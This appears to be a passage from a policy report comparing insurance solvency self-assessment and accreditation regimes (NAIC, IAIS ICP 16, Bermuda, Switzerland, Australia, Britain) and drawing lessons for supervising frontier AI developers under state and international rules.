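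Accreditation's record is much better on statutes than on supervision. By 2001 the NAIC had accredited 47 states and the District of Columbia, and GAO called the resulting consistency far superior to what had existed before. State insurance departments employed 471 financial analysts in 2000, up from 165 in 1990. Insolvencies fell from 276 in 1986–92, about 39 a year, to 109 in 1993–2000, about 14 a year. GAO thought several factors had probably contributed to the fall, and the programme's effect can't be isolated from these figures.

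But in 1993 Fogel reported that, in seven of the ten states accredited the year before, examinations generally hadn't followed the NAIC's handbook in areas crucial to solvency. The NAIC had accredited four states on condition that they pass another full review within a year, and had not told the public. GAO's 2001 review found better procedures but also the scoring flaws in Tennessee. The programme required states to have legal power over changes of ownership but didn't check how well departments vetted new owners, and Frankel got in through weak vetting. The current standards cover such vetting. For the ORSA, the NAIC's accreditation committee also proposed a guideline that the lead state should analyse each group's report and share the analysis with the other states concerned within 120 days. Such a guideline lets accreditation check whether anyone reads the report, as well as whether the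 law requires one.

Critics can also object that a private association is making law. Legislators can vote against a required statute, but then their state's insurers face extra examinations. Changes to practice standards, or to manuals that the standards refer to, need no waiting period or legislative vote. Indiana's code refers to the NAIC's programme, but partly addresses this objection by requiring the insurance department to report each new version to legislators before implementing it.

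The secrecy is harder to defend. GAO's auditors could not attend the meetings where the committee decided on accreditation. The NAIC told them it had no minutes of the March 1993 meeting, at which the committee suspended New York's accreditation and considered withdrawing Florida's and Wisconsin's but did not. Outsiders could not check whether the committee had treated the three states alike.

### Would it work for state AI laws?

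No state yet relies on another state's examination of a frontier AI developer, so an AI accreditation scheme would not currently save regulators any work. That saving was the main incentive in insurance, where commissioners already had a legal duty to examine out-of-state companies. An AI scheme would have to rely on peer pressure, as the NAIC's did before 1994. The NAIC's scheme did bring in 19 states in that period, but Congress was threatening to take over insurance regulation and the date of the sanction was approaching.

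The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. The NAIC expected about 300 ORSA reports a year, and insurers with a stake in accreditation are spread around the country. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most of the American ones are based in California. A state with no developer has no local company to lobby for accreditation and little reason to build an examination department. It needs assurance that California's supervision is good, which a credible outside review of one or two departments might provide but fifty matching statutes would not.

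The same incentive could work for frontier AI if at least two states required regular examinations of the same developers. Each state's law could then accept another state's examination only if the other state met common standards for powers, staff and methods. Legislators could write such a clause in advance with very little effort, and it would take effect once a second state began examining. Developers would probably support it for the same reason insurers did, and ask for similar conditions on thresholds and confidentiality.

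The standards would have to concentrate on what departments do. If a state's examiners can't evaluate a frontier model, their report is no use to another state, however closely the state's statute follows the model law. Washington's experience suggests that accreditation can help a department get money for staff, and Tennessee's suggests that averaging scores can hide the failure that matters most. As with the ORSA, the detail belongs in a manual that regulators can update, not in the statute. The NAIC's 2020 changes to its model laws on insurance groups became an accreditation standard only on 1 January 2026, according to its accreditation committee, and a similar delay would leave AI laws far behind the technology.

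In a 2026 interstate project, states have started with a shared examination method instead of a shared law. About 11 or 12 states are testing an NAIC tool for examining how insurers govern and use AI systems, according to Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026). The tool doesn't cover the companies that train frontier models. But states would need something like it to rely on each other's examinations of those companies, because a state can't judge another's report without knowing what the examiners tested.

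## The global insurance standard and how far countries follow it

The IAIS, the voluntary association of insurance supervisors, publishes Insurance Core Principles (ICPs), which describe what a competent national supervisor does. Countries' performance can be graded against them, but the IAIS can't make a legislature act or penalise one that doesn't. Countries face no sanction comparable to that for American states outside the NAIC's accreditation scheme, whose insurers are exposed to extra examinations.

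### How a principle works without legal force

The IAIS's *ICP and ComFrame Online Tool* sets out each principle in three layers. The first is the principle statement, a sentence or two about what must exist in every country. ICP 16's statement is that the supervisor requires insurers to have a firm-wide framework for identifying, measuring, reporting and managing their risks. The second layer is standards, which a country should meet to show that it follows the principle. ICP 16 has 16 of them. The third layer is guidance, which explains the standards and creates no requirements. It uses "should" for recommendations and "may" for suggestions.

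Nearly every standard in ICP 16 begins with "The supervisor requires". An insurer therefore has a duty only once its country imposes one, and the country can choose how to impose it and how to adapt it to small or simple firms.

Assessors rate each standard on the following scale, leaving aside any that don't apply to the country:

- Observed: the supervisor has the necessary powers and practices and uses them.
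- Largely Observed: only minor shortcomings remain.
- Partly Observed: the shortcomings raise doubts about whether the supervisor can get there.
- Not Observed: the country has made no substantive progress.

A country can earn the top rating, Observed, on a standard through established practice without explicit legal backing, if the supervisor can substantiate the practice and the people affected generally accept it. A law that nobody applies is not enough. The principle as a whole is rated Observed only if every applicable standard is.

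A country can assess itself against the principles or bring in outsiders to do it. The IMF and World Bank also use the principles when they review national financial systems. The country can decide whether to publish the result, so the pressure to improve is mostly reputational.

### What the ORSA standards require

Six of the 16 standards deal with the ORSA. Under 16.10, supervisors require insurers to perform one "regularly" and to assess their risk management and their current and likely future solvency. The IAIS sets no interval. Under its guidance, insurers should also perform a new assessment when their risks change significantly, and document their results, reasoning, calculations and planned actions.

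Standard 16.11 makes the board and senior management responsible for the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Its guidance recommends independent validation to test whether the ORSA works. The American attestation covers less, since the officer confirms only that the insurer applies the process it describes and that the board received the report.

The assessment must cover every relevant material risk that the insurer could reasonably foresee (16.12). At a minimum, it has to deal with liquidity, operational, concentration, market, credit and insurance risk, plus group risk if the insurer belongs to a group. Supervisors add tests of economic shocks and of large exposures to single counterparties "as necessary". Under 16.13, the insurer works out the financial resources it needs for its own plans and risk appetite, and judges the quality of its capital as well as the amount. Under the guidance,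 insurers should not assume they can raise new capital when they need it.

Standard 16.14 requires a continuity analysis, which assesses whether the firm can stay in business over a longer period than the capital formula covers. The guidance suggests three to five years. Suppose the river-valley insurer has bought its extra reinsurance and now has exactly the £100m it needs. If its other business grows by 10% a year, the £80m it needs for everything except flood becomes about £106m after three years. Combined with the £60m for flood, its total need is then √(60² + 106²), or about £122m. The firm just passes a one-year test, but over three years it must keep £22m of profits or find the money elsewhere. If its reinsurers also withdrew after a flood, the gap would be much larger.

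The guidance also recommends reverse stress testing, in which the insurer starts from its own failure and works back to the events that would probably cause it. The method could suit AI developers, who may find it easier to describe an unacceptable outcome than to estimate its probability.

Finally, under 16.16, the supervisor reviews the ORSA and requires improvements where necessary. According to the guidance, supervisors should see the material results and key assumptions, be able to order further calculations, and respond to inadequate work by requiring more reporting or imposing additional requirements. They should impose extra capital only in appropriate circumstances and under a transparent framework, because routine additions would undermine the common formula.

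### Extra duties for international groups

ComFrame adds standards for internationally active insurance groups, broadly the large ones with substantial business in several countries. It makes much of what is optional in ICP 16 a fixed expectation. Every group's ORSA must include the tests of economic shocks and counterparties that ICP 16 requires only "as necessary". The group must use an economic capital model, its own model of how much capital its risks require, whereas an ordinary insurer can usually choose a simpler method. It also needs a recovery plan, a prepared set of options for restoring its finances after severe stress, and must report on its liquidity at least once a year.

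The group-wide ORSA must consider whether capital can move between subsidiaries, since a surplus in one country may not be available to pay claims in another. The guidance extends the assessment to group companies that no supervisor regulates. If a sister company of the river-valley insurer lent money against houses in the valley, the group would have to count those loans even if the lender weren't an insurer.

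An independent reviewer must also review the group's risk management framework at least every three years. The reviewer can be an employee who was neither responsible for the part under review nor actively involved in it. When the IAIS consulted on the draft, the International Actuarial Association argued that this rule, among others, should apply to groups of any size.

### The 2019 text and the 2024 revisions

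In November 2019, the IAIS adopted the version of ICP 16 that it later tested. In March 2024 it consulted on changes to the standards on investments (16.6), liquidity (16.9) and recovery planning (16.15). It adopted revisions on 5 December 2024, and its online edition still gave that as the latest date in 2026. The wording of 16.10, 16.14 and 16.16 is the same as in the tested version, so the findings on those standards still apply to the current text.

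The requirements for recovery planning have changed. Under the 2019 wording, supervisors required insurers to think through recovery scenarios "as necessary". Now all insurers must evaluate their options for recovering from severe stress, in a way that suits their size and complexity. Supervisors must have established criteria for deciding which insurers have to write a full plan. Full plans are required at least from insurers that are systemically important or whose failure would be critical. Ratings against the old standard are therefore weak evidence of compliance with the new one.

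Since 2019, the guidance on which risks to consider has also expanded to mention climate-related and other emerging risks. The IAIS could add these without changing the standard, which refers only to material risks.

### The 2024 peer review

The IAIS's *Peer review of enterprise risk management for solvency purposes* (2024) is the best public evidence of how far countries follow ICP 16. In October 2023, the IAIS launched an online questionnaire open to all its members, with 55 scored questions, ten open questions about supervisory practice and three optional questions on particular risks. Sixty-seven authorities answered, 42% of the membership by the IAIS's count.

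The IAIS scored the authorities' answers against numerical criteria instead of having the authorities rate themselves. A team of seven experts, all from participating supervisors, then reviewed the results and drafted a report on each authority. The authorities sent 292 comments, and the team accepted corrections that came with enough supporting information. The review didn't cover ComFrame.

Overall, five authorities were Observed, 42 Largely Observed, 19 Partly Observed and one Not Observed.

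| Region | Authorities (share taking part) | Observed | Largely | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 7 (100%) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe | 13 (62%) | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Central and Eastern Europe, Transcaucasia | 13 (48%) | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia-Oceania | 11 (46%) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Offshore and Caribbean | 6 (32%) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 6 (55%) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
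| Middle East and North Africa | 5 (45%) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6 (25%) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The North American figure of 100% treats the United States as one member, although only Connecticut, Illinois, Nebraska and New York answered.

Few authorities are in the top category, partly because a single weak standard out of 16 is enough to exclude them. A supervisor with an independent 90% chance of meeting each standard would have less than a one in five chance of meeting all 16. The differences between countries matter more. Of the 20 authorities in countries that belong to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, 17 were rated Observed or Largely Observed, compared with 19 of the 34 in countries that belong to neither the board nor the OECD.

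Results for standard 16.10, the basic duty to perform an ORSA, were unusually polarised, with 64% of authorities rated Observed, 28% Not Observed and only about five authorities in between. This is to be expected, because a country usually either requires insurers to assess themselves or doesn't. About 19 of these countries had no such requirement.

The overall ratings may not fully reflect this. A country with no ORSA duty can hardly have only "minor shortcomings" under ICP 16. The 19 authorities without the duty could all be among the 20 rated Partly or Not Observed overall, but only IAIS members can see the individual results, so the public can't check whether any of the 19 received a higher rating.

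Other gaps were in how the ORSA was used. More than a fifth of authorities were rated Not Observed on the standard for board responsibility (16.11). Some lacked clear legal power to make insurers address supervisors' concerns promptly, and the IAIS urged them to create a formal mechanism. Coverage of newer risks was also uneven. Of the 50 authorities that answered the optional question on cyber risk, 42% said their rules covered it fully and explicitly, and 26% said their rules did not address it. For climate risk, the figures were 37% and 27%.

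### What supervisors' own answers can show

The questionnaire is good at finding missing rules, because a supervisor has little reason to invent a gap in its own law. The finding that more than a quarter of participants had no ORSA duty is therefore credible, and it probably understates the problem across the membership. Authorities that volunteer for a review are likely to be better prepared than those that don't, and participation was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where half the respondents were rated only Partly Observed. Japan, India, mainland China and Bermuda are also missing, so the sample leaves out some very large markets.

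The IAIS's desk review is much weaker evidence about what supervisors do. The IAIS's own method requires matching practice as well as a law, but written answers can't establish whether an analyst reads the reports or notices a risk such as mortgages in a river valley. Assessors in a fuller review might meet insurers, actuaries and consumer groups as well as the supervisor. The NAIC's accreditation teams spend several days reviewing a department's files, and even they nearly passed Tennessee. The IAIS acknowledges the limits of its review and reserves recommendations to individual countries for more intensive programmes.

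The answers to the open questions do include some signs that supervisors seriously challenge insurers. A supervisor in Asia-Oceania imposed extra capital on insurers with significant weaknesses in governance, risk culture and risk management. One in Western Europe stopped an insurer from paying dividends because the insurer hadn't properly explained its capital and liquidity. Another compares scenarios across similar insurers to find outliers, which helps because each firm chooses its own. The IAIS picked these cases as illustrations and doesn't name the countries, so they show that supervisors take such action but not how often.

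The review measures whether countries follow the standard. It does not examine whether insurers in countries with an ORSA duty fail less often than others, so it leaves open whether the standard works.

### Too much detail or too little compliance?

Insurers thought the standard went too far. The IAIS's *Public consultation comments on revised ICPs 8, 15, 16 and ERM-related terms* (2018) collects the responses to a draft open for comment from November 2017 to January 2018. Insurance Europe, a trade body, called much of the guidance too detailed for smaller firms with simple, short-term business. Swiss Re objected to passages that assigned tasks to particular functions inside a company, and Prudential Financial wanted the IAIS to concentrate on outcomes. Cincinnati Insurance Company wanted the IAIS to drop ICP 16 because it considered existing American regulation sufficient.

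Some of the objections were about supervisors' power to intervene. The Institute of International Finance and the Geneva Association, in a joint response, strongly opposed any use of the ORSA as a basis for regulatory action. The ACLI would have allowed supervisors to intervene over bad internal processes only in the rare cases where these had left the insurer in a hazardous financial condition. A forward-looking assessment would usually come too late to do much good by then.

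The ACLI and Swiss Re had a better argument against prescribed stress tests, which they thought contradicted the idea of an insurer's "own" view. But a supervisor can run a standard test alongside an insurer's assessment, and needs one to compare insurers.

Others wanted a firmer text. Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries asked the IAIS to delete "where appropriate" from a passage on using adverse scenarios to set risk limits, because it couldn't see when using them would be inappropriate. The current version omits the phrase. It also follows, almost word for word, the NAIC's request to clarify that only some insurers use internal models. The IAIS conceded less on the larger disputes. Supervisors may still prescribe tests when warranted, and the guidance still recommends reverse stress testing, which Insurance Europe had wanted to leave to each insurer's discretion.

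The complaint that the guidance is too detailed is much weaker because the guidance isn't binding and assessors don't grade it. The complaint is stronger if a national supervisor copies the guidance into its own rules, as a cautious one might. But detail can't explain the biggest gap the peer review found. Standard 16.10, which 28% of authorities did not meet, is one sentence long and prescribes no method.

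The evidence on the more specific standards is mixed. Only 28% of authorities were rated fully Observed on detailed liquidity management and 21% on recovery planning, the lowest figures of all. The IAIS said its 2024 revisions were partly meant to address "perceived over-prescriptiveness" in this area. But it also found that countries interpreted "as necessary" inconsistently, and it responded with a more definite rule on recovery planning. These requirements were also among the newest, so some countries may not have had time to catch up.

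A short, firm duty with detailed but optional guidance therefore seems sensible, because insurers can dispute the guidance but countries have no good excuse for not imposing the duty.

### An AI standard before any AI law

An international body could copy this structure for frontier AI. The standard might be one sentence saying that supervisors should require developers to assess regularly whether their models could cause severe harm and whether their safeguards are adequate. Guidance would cover the assessment methods, and the body could revise the guidance as the methods changed.

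Before any country had put that sentence into law, it would have been useful mainly as a draft. The IAIS's 2007 guidance paper gave legislators and regulators a name and an outline to work from, and gave companies operating in several countries some prospect of similar rules. The IAIS was generalising from experience, because British insurers were already assessing themselves under supervision. An AI body that wrote a standard before any country had tried one would be guessing which parts were workable, so it would do better to keep the binding text short and wait for a few national trials before adding to it.

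A standard for AI would also need supervisors to apply it. The members of the IAIS already had staff and legal powers over insurers, so they could act on a standard that used the words "the supervisor requires". In a country with no AI supervisor, developers could follow the standard voluntarily, but nobody could order a company to redo a poor assessment. A questionnaire like the IAIS's would still be cheap there, and it would show the government which powers it lacked before it needed them.

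Averages would be of little use for AI, because if 70% of countries met the standard but the few with frontier developers did not, the standard would have failed. With so few relevant countries, ratings would also be hard to keep private. Even in the IAIS's table, anyone can work out that New York was rated Largely Observed, because all seven North American authorities were. Publishing each country's result from the start would be simpler, though governments might then be less willing to take part or admit to gaps.

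The IAIS's timetable would be far too slow for frontier AI. It released the draft of ICP 16 in November 2017, adopted the text two years later and published the first results in October 2024. An AI body could move faster by sending out its questionnaire with the draft standard. The first answers would then show what countries already had in place and which requirements they found unclear.

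## Four national versions: Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain

Bermuda, Switzerland, Australia and Britain have each designed their own version of the self-assessment that ICP 16 calls for. Switzerland, Australia and Britain cover small insurers that American states would exempt. Australia and Britain also let the supervisor directly raise a firm's capital requirement if it doubts the firm's assessment.

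### Bermuda: part of the annual return

The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) supervises insurers on an island that specialises in reinsurance. It requires a Commercial Insurer's Solvency Self-Assessment (CISSA), and Deloitte's *Bermuda Reporting Requirements* (2019) also lists a version for groups, the GSSA. Under the principles in the BMA's *Consultation Paper on Commercial Insurer's Solvency Self Assessment* (2010), the assessment should cover all material risks, look ahead and work out the financial resources the business needs, and the board and senior management have a role in it. The BMA also proposed a "use test", under which the insurer should use the assessment to run its business.

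Insurers file the CISSA as Schedule IX of their annual capital and solvency return, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2024 Year end General Business Handbook* (2024) and, for life insurers, its *2024 Year end Long Term Instructions Handbook* (2024). According to the Authority's *2024 Year End Insurance Group Instructions Handbook* (2024), every insurance group and every insurer in Classes 3A, 3B, 4, C, D and E must submit the return by its filing date. Those six classes are Bermuda's commercial insurers, so the type of licence decides who files, rather than a premium threshold as in the United States. Captives, which companies own to insure themselves, mostly hold other classes of licence. In the United States, the NAIC's manual now tells groups to include their captives in the ORSA Summary Report.

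The same return contains the information that determines an insurer's Enhanced Capital Requirement and Target Capital Level, which Bermuda's solvency rules prescribe. The BMA can therefore compare the insurer's own assessment with the requirement the formula produces. The self-assessment doesn't set the requirement, but the BMA can ask the insurer about a large gap between the two.

General insurers also file standard schedules on where their premiums come from and a separate return on catastrophe risk. If the insurer in the river valley were Bermudian, the BMA would have some information about its exposure to floods even if the firm's own assessment never mentioned them. But a breakdown by region might not show that the firm's business was concentrated in one valley.

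The Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) also compares assessments across the market. For a public report on liquidity risk among life insurers, it reviewed the practices insurers described in their CISSAs alongside their investments and stress-test results. An AI supervisor could do the same with developers' assessments, though there are so few developers that it would be hard to keep them anonymous.

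### Switzerland: every year of the plan

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, sets out its requirements in its circular *ORSA* (2015), which expands on an article of the government's insurance ordinance. A revised insurance law and ordinance came into force on 1 January 2024. FINMA (2024) then updated its circulars, and the new ORSA text has applied since 1 September 2024.

The revision brought in smaller insurers, those in supervisory categories 4 and 5, which had to submit their first report by 31 January 2026. A Swiss insurer can apply for an exemption but has to give reasons, whereas American law automatically exempts insurers whose premiums are low enough. FINMA can limit an exemption to the type, scope or frequency of reporting, and can later withdraw it. All Swiss insurers and reinsurers, branches of foreign insurers and the groups that FINMA supervises must carry out the assessment, according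 to FINMA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*.

FINMA also shortened the circular, deleting 13 numbered paragraphs and adding three. The report now needs only a management summary, the results, conclusions and definitions of terms. The conclusions must include the insurer's view of how well the ORSA helps it run the business. A regulator who answered the NAIC's 2025 survey wanted something similar from American insurers.

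The analysis behind the report is demanding. The insurer chooses its own scenarios, but together they must cover the whole planning period, and it must consider how one event would lead to another and how its managers would respond. It then assesses its capital in each year, under each scenario and from every relevant perspective, including the regulator's. An insurer with a three-year plan, four scenarios and two perspectives would have 24 results.

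Two of FINMA's requirements would be particularly useful in the river-valley case. Insurers must list and analyse material concentrations of risk, including by location, which should reveal the flood risk. They must also highlight how different types of risk depend on each other, which should reveal the link to mortgages in the same valley. The weakness is that each insurer defines what counts as material.

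Swiss directors and executives must take the ORSA's results into account in their decisions and regularly assess whether it is suitable for steering the business. The circular doesn't call for a signed attestation. The Swiss Solvency Test, which has its own circular, determines required capital, and the ORSA circular gives FINMA no power to raise that requirement because of an ORSA. FINMA can order a further report if the insurer's risks change or if it decides to supervise the firm more closely.

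### Australia: last year's plan against what happened

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises both banks and insurers, and it uses the banks' term, ICAAP, for both. APRA's *GPS 110 Capital Adequacy* (2023) contains the rules for general insurers and their groups. Life and health insurers have parallel standards, and guidance from APRA (2026) covers all three types of insurer as well as banks. A separate standard, CPS 220, covers risk management and requires a business plan. An American ORSA Summary Report combines material that Australia divides between the two standards.

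The ICAAP is the insurer's process for managing its risks and capital. A summary statement describes that process, including its capital targets, main assumptions and triggers for review. The insurer also sends APRA an annual report on how the process has worked, within three months of the end of the reporting period.

In that report, the insurer has to compare its actual results with the plan in its previous report, including what it did about capital. If the river-valley insurer had planned to raise £70m from its shareholders and raised only £30m, it would have to show and analyse the difference. This makes it harder to file the same reassuring plan every year. A similar rule could work well for AI developers, who could compare last year's forecast of a model's dangerous capabilities with what they later measured.

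The annual report must also break down the use of capital, "as relevant", by business activity, group member, geography and type of risk. That qualifier gives insurers some room to omit categories. In 2026, American life insurers called a similar breakdown by risk artificial, but Australia's rule at least shows that a supervisor can require one and still let firms run their own process.

The CEO signs a declaration, which the board has approved, about three matters:

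- whether the insurer managed its capital in line with the ICAAP and, if not, how and why it departed from it;
- whether the insurer has assessed its capital targets as adequate;
- whether the report is accurate in all material respects.

An American chief risk officer vouches for something like the first of these, but not the other two. At least every three years, a qualified person independent of capital management must also review whether the ICAAP is adequate and effective. Between reports, the insurer must tell APRA as soon as practicable about any significant departure from the ICAAP, or any actual or expected breach of its capital requirement.

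APRA also covers insurers that have stopped selling policies, some of which the American rules do not cover. An Australian general insurer that has stopped selling policies can go without an ICAAP only if it keeps a rolling three-year plan for paying off its remaining claims. It must review the plan every year and send it to APRA, and its actuary normally has to review it too.

### Britain: European rules in a British rulebook

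The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over insurance supervision from the FSA in 2013. After Britain left the EU, the PRA restated the EU-derived insurance law in its own rulebook, with effect from 31 December 2024 (PRA, *Review of Solvency II*, 2024). The ORSA duty is now in the rulebook's Conditions Governing Business part, and the PRA explains what it expects in a supervisory statement, first issued as PRA (2016).

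Very little of the statement changed. Most of its paragraphs are still dated November 2016, and one still tells groups to consider the risks from "non-EEA entities", although Britain has left the European Economic Area. The PRA did not bring back the FSA's practice of giving each insurer its own capital figure.

The changes around the ORSA are more significant:

- The PRA raised the size at which an insurer enters the main regime. Grant Thornton's *Solvency UK* gives the new premium threshold as £25m, which is still a small fraction of the American $500m.
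- Since 30 June 2026, insurers have also had to prepare a solvent exit analysis, which looks at how the firm could close its business while it can still pay its debts. The PRA lets them include it in the ORSA, according to Kistnassamy, Ford and Stroud (2024), in *Solvent Exit Planning for Insurers*.
- The PRA can now set a capital add-on that moves with figures the firm calculates, as Financial Institutions News' *PRA publishes policy statement on Solvency II reform* (2024) reported. An add-on for the river-valley insurer could rise as it sold more policies there.

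The board has more to do in Britain than in the United States. The PRA expects it to own the ORSA and steer the process. The report should show that the board signed it off, and record the conclusions and actions the board agreed. The PRA suggests keeping a log of decisions and a list of follow-up actions assigned to named people. It also asks for reverse stress tests, which ICP 16 only recommends for most insurers. It notes that good reports are often "not too long", whereas some American health insurers' reports run to hundreds of pages.

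### The five regimes compared

| | United States | Bermuda | Switzerland | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Insurers with at least $500m of premium, or in a group with at least $1bn | Commercial insurers and insurance groups | All insurers, foreign branches and supervised groups; exemption from reporting on application | All general insurers and groups, with parallel rules for life and health insurers | Insurers above a low size threshold, groups, foreign branches and Lloyd's |
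| Frequency | Assessment yearly and after significant changes; report yearly | Yearly, in the capital and solvency return | Yearly, by 31 January; FINMA can order more | Yearly, within three months; prompt notice of significant departures | The firm's policy sets the timing and the triggers for extra assessments |
| Recipient | Lead state's commissioner; home state's on request | BMA | FINMA | APRA | PRA |
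| Board's role | Receives the report | Has a role in the assessment alongside senior management | Uses the results in decisions | Approves the ICAAP and the CEO's declaration | Owns the process and signs it off |
| Supervisor's power over capital | None in the Model Act | Can compare the assessment with the formula, which sets the requirement | None in the ORSA circular | Can add to the requirement or change the formula for one insurer | Can set a capital add-on on specified grounds |
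| Penalty | Daily fine for a late report | Leaving out the assessment makes a compulsory return incomplete | None in the circular | None in the standard | None in the statement, but poor governance can lead to an add-on |
| How far ahead | The business plan, usually three to five years | Forward-looking, with no fixed period in the 2010 principles | Every year of the planning period | Three years | Three to five years |

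The penalty row is the least informative, because supervisors can usually enforce these duties under their general insurance laws. For example, an Australian insurer that ignores GPS 110 breaches a standard made under the Insurance Act 1973, even though the standard sets no fine itself.

The British ORSA has more in common with Australia's insurance ICAAP than with the American ORSA, despite the shared name. In both Australia and Britain, the board has to take a position on the assessment, and the supervisor can respond by raising required capital. In the United States, the board only has to receive a document, and the commissioner needs authority from outside the Model Act to act on the insurer's capital.

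### From a firm's assessment to its required capital

How much the supervisor's judgement matters depends partly on what the formula already covers. Australia's standard method has a charge for a single large event, or a series of smaller ones, within a year. It would therefore cover the flood that the invented formula in the river-valley example missed.

Suppose that, after buying extra reinsurance, the insurer has charges of £40m for its investments, £40m for ordinary insurance risk and £60m for the flood. APRA's method adds the two insurance charges to get £100m, and assumes a 20% correlation between insurance losses and investment losses:

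√(40² + 100² + 2 × 0.2 × 40 × 100) = √13,200 ≈ 115

The insurer has £100m of capital, so it would fall about £15m short of the formula's requirement, even without the separate charges for operational risk and large individual investments.

The 20% correlation is too low for this insurer if many of its investments are mortgages on houses in the valley. APRA uses 50% for firms that insure mortgage lenders, which would raise the total to about £125m. If the flood and investment losses always arrived together, the insurer would need the full £140m. The firm's own assessment should show how closely the two losses are linked, and APRA could then add a supervisory adjustment of £25m to the £115m. APRA need only believe that there are "prudential reasons" for an adjustment. The insurer's capital would then have to exceed £140m at all times.

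The public wouldn't see the adjustment, because APRA forbids insurers to disclose one. An Australian insurer must publish its capital and the amount the standard method prescribes. If the insurer raised its capital to £150m, it would publish a ratio of about 1.3, but its capital would be only about 1.07 times the adjusted requirement.

The PRA needs a more specific ground for a capital add-on. The grounds in the PRA's *Solvency II* (2024) include a significant deviation of the firm's risks from the assumptions behind its capital requirement, and a significant deviation from the governance rules. The ORSA is relevant to both. An insurer that uses the standard formula must explain in its ORSA report where its own risks depart from the formula's assumptions and whether the formula is still appropriate. A river-valley insurer that reported this honestly would therefore give the PRA the main argument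 for an add-on.

In these regimes, the governance ground for extra capital comes closest to a penalty for a poor self-assessment. The PRA's *Draft amendments to statement of policy* (2024) identify the governance rules as a range of rules in Conditions Governing Business, including those on the ORSA. A seriously deficient ORSA could therefore be a reason to require extra capital, even if the firm's risks were ordinary.

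Linking the assessment this closely to the capital requirement can discourage candour, since a firm that admits to a problem may have to raise money. The American and Swiss rules avoid this by keeping the two separate. But an insurer that expects a capital add-on still has reason to be open if someone is likely to find the problem anyway. Australia's independent reviews and its comparison of plans with results make discovery more likely, and a CEO who leaves out a known problem has signed a false declaration. Without such checks, a direct link to capital would probably encourage insurers to write cautious reports that admit little.

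### The complaint about twelve months

One respondent to the NAIC's 2025 survey raised a problem with global insurers whose capital models look only 12 months ahead, giving Bermuda, Canada and the UK as examples. The respondent asked how this fits with the American practice of projecting capital over a three-to-five-year business plan.

The complaint combines two periods. A capital model usually estimates how much the insurer could lose in the next year. Australia's formula, for example, is set so that the insurer can still cover its liabilities after a year of losses at the 99.5% confidence level. A self-assessment has to cover a longer period, as the continuity analysis in ICP 16 does. APRA requires three-year projections, and the PRA describes forecasts of three to five years as good practice. In guidance first issued in 2013, the PRA told firms to look beyond one year to the medium and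 long term.

So the complaint is wrong about what British supervisors expect of an ORSA. It may still be right about particular reports, if a group sends an American commissioner the output of its one-year model without the projections. The American manual is not entirely clear. Its section on capital gives "the next one to three years" as an example of a longer-term business cycle, although under the manual the horizon should generally match the insurer's plan. The NAIC's staff referred the question to a drafting group.

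An example in the staff's own training slides from 2026 shows why the later years matter. It is for an insurer that reports under Solvency II, and it projects the following figures:

| | Now | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital available | 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,780 |
| Capital required | 700 | 775 | 800 |
| Coverage | 229% | 232% | 223% |

Coverage improves in the first year and then falls, which a 12-month projection would miss. The slide gives 254% for the final year, but 1,780 divided by 800 is 223%. The printed ratio makes a decline look like an improvement, so a commissioner who receives a foreign report should check the projected figures as well as the length of the projection.

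### Filing a foreign report in the United States

Suppose a British group with $20bn of premiums owns an American insurer with $700m. The insurer must file an ORSA Summary Report and would like to send the lead state's commissioner the group's British ORSA report instead.

Section 5C of the Model Act, the rule on reusing reports, allows this in principle if the report is the most recent one, "substantially similar" and comparable in content. The Act doesn't define "comparable", so the commissioner must decide. Under the manual, the commissioner should speak to the group's main supervisor, in this case the PRA, and confirm that the report either met British requirements or is consistent with the relevant parts of ICP 16. The commissioner then decides whether more information is needed.

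Several things would probably be missing, of which the signature is the easiest to supply. Section 5C offers another way to comply with subsection A, the duty to submit a report, but the attestation is in subsection B, so on a strict reading the insurer still needs a signed statement from its chief risk officer or an equivalent executive. The PRA expects evidence that the board signed off the ORSA, but it doesn't ask in its statement for a personal attestation of this kind.

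The description of the risk management process may also be incomplete. The PRA expects an insurer to set out its ORSA process in a policy document separate from the report, and FINMA's minimum contents for a report don't include a description of the process. The American manual devotes a section of the report to the process. The group could attach its policy, since the Act lets an insurer file several reports. An Australian group would need to attach its ICAAP summary statement, and probably documents that it keeps under CPS 220.

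The most serious gap is likely to be in the coverage of the American insurer. A $150m flood loss would be more than a fifth of the subsidiary's annual premiums but less than 1% of the group's. The group could reasonably leave it out as immaterial, although it might ruin the subsidiary, which owes money to American policyholders. The PRA expects a single group report to cover each entity in suitable detail, but that may not be the detail an American commissioner wants. No existing document will fill this gap unless somebody has assessed the subsidiary separately.

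The British report may cover group capital better than an American one. The PRA expects it to explain the group's solvency position, the benefit of diversification, the capital of important subsidiaries and whether money could move between them. An American commissioner would learn more from this than from a report on a subsidiary alone, especially about whether the parent could rescue it.

The manual offers a more sensible arrangement than full substitution. An insurer whose main supervisor is foreign can file a report on the American business only, as long as the lead state also receives a report on the rest of the group from that supervisor or the insurer. The commissioner then gets an assessment of the company whose policyholders are at risk, and the group doesn't have to rewrite its British report. State AI laws could do the same for developers that already report abroad, by accepting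 the foreign report for company-wide matters and listing exactly what a local supplement must contain.

One respondent to the NAIC's survey raised a harder case, asking what should happen when a foreign insurer's American branch or small subsidiary has no lead state and falls below the premium threshold, and the insurer's foreign report isn't comparable to an American one. The NAIC's staff suggested further discussion. For now, the insurer doesn't have to file anything unless a commissioner orders it to.

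## Banks' own capital assessments before the 2008 crisis

Banks send their self-assessments to supervisors in confidence, as insurers do. But two of Britain's largest banks failed within two years of writing their first ones, and the official inquiries into the failures published figures that would normally have stayed private. These figures allow a rare comparison between what a firm told its supervisor and what then happened to it.

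### What Basel II asked banks to do

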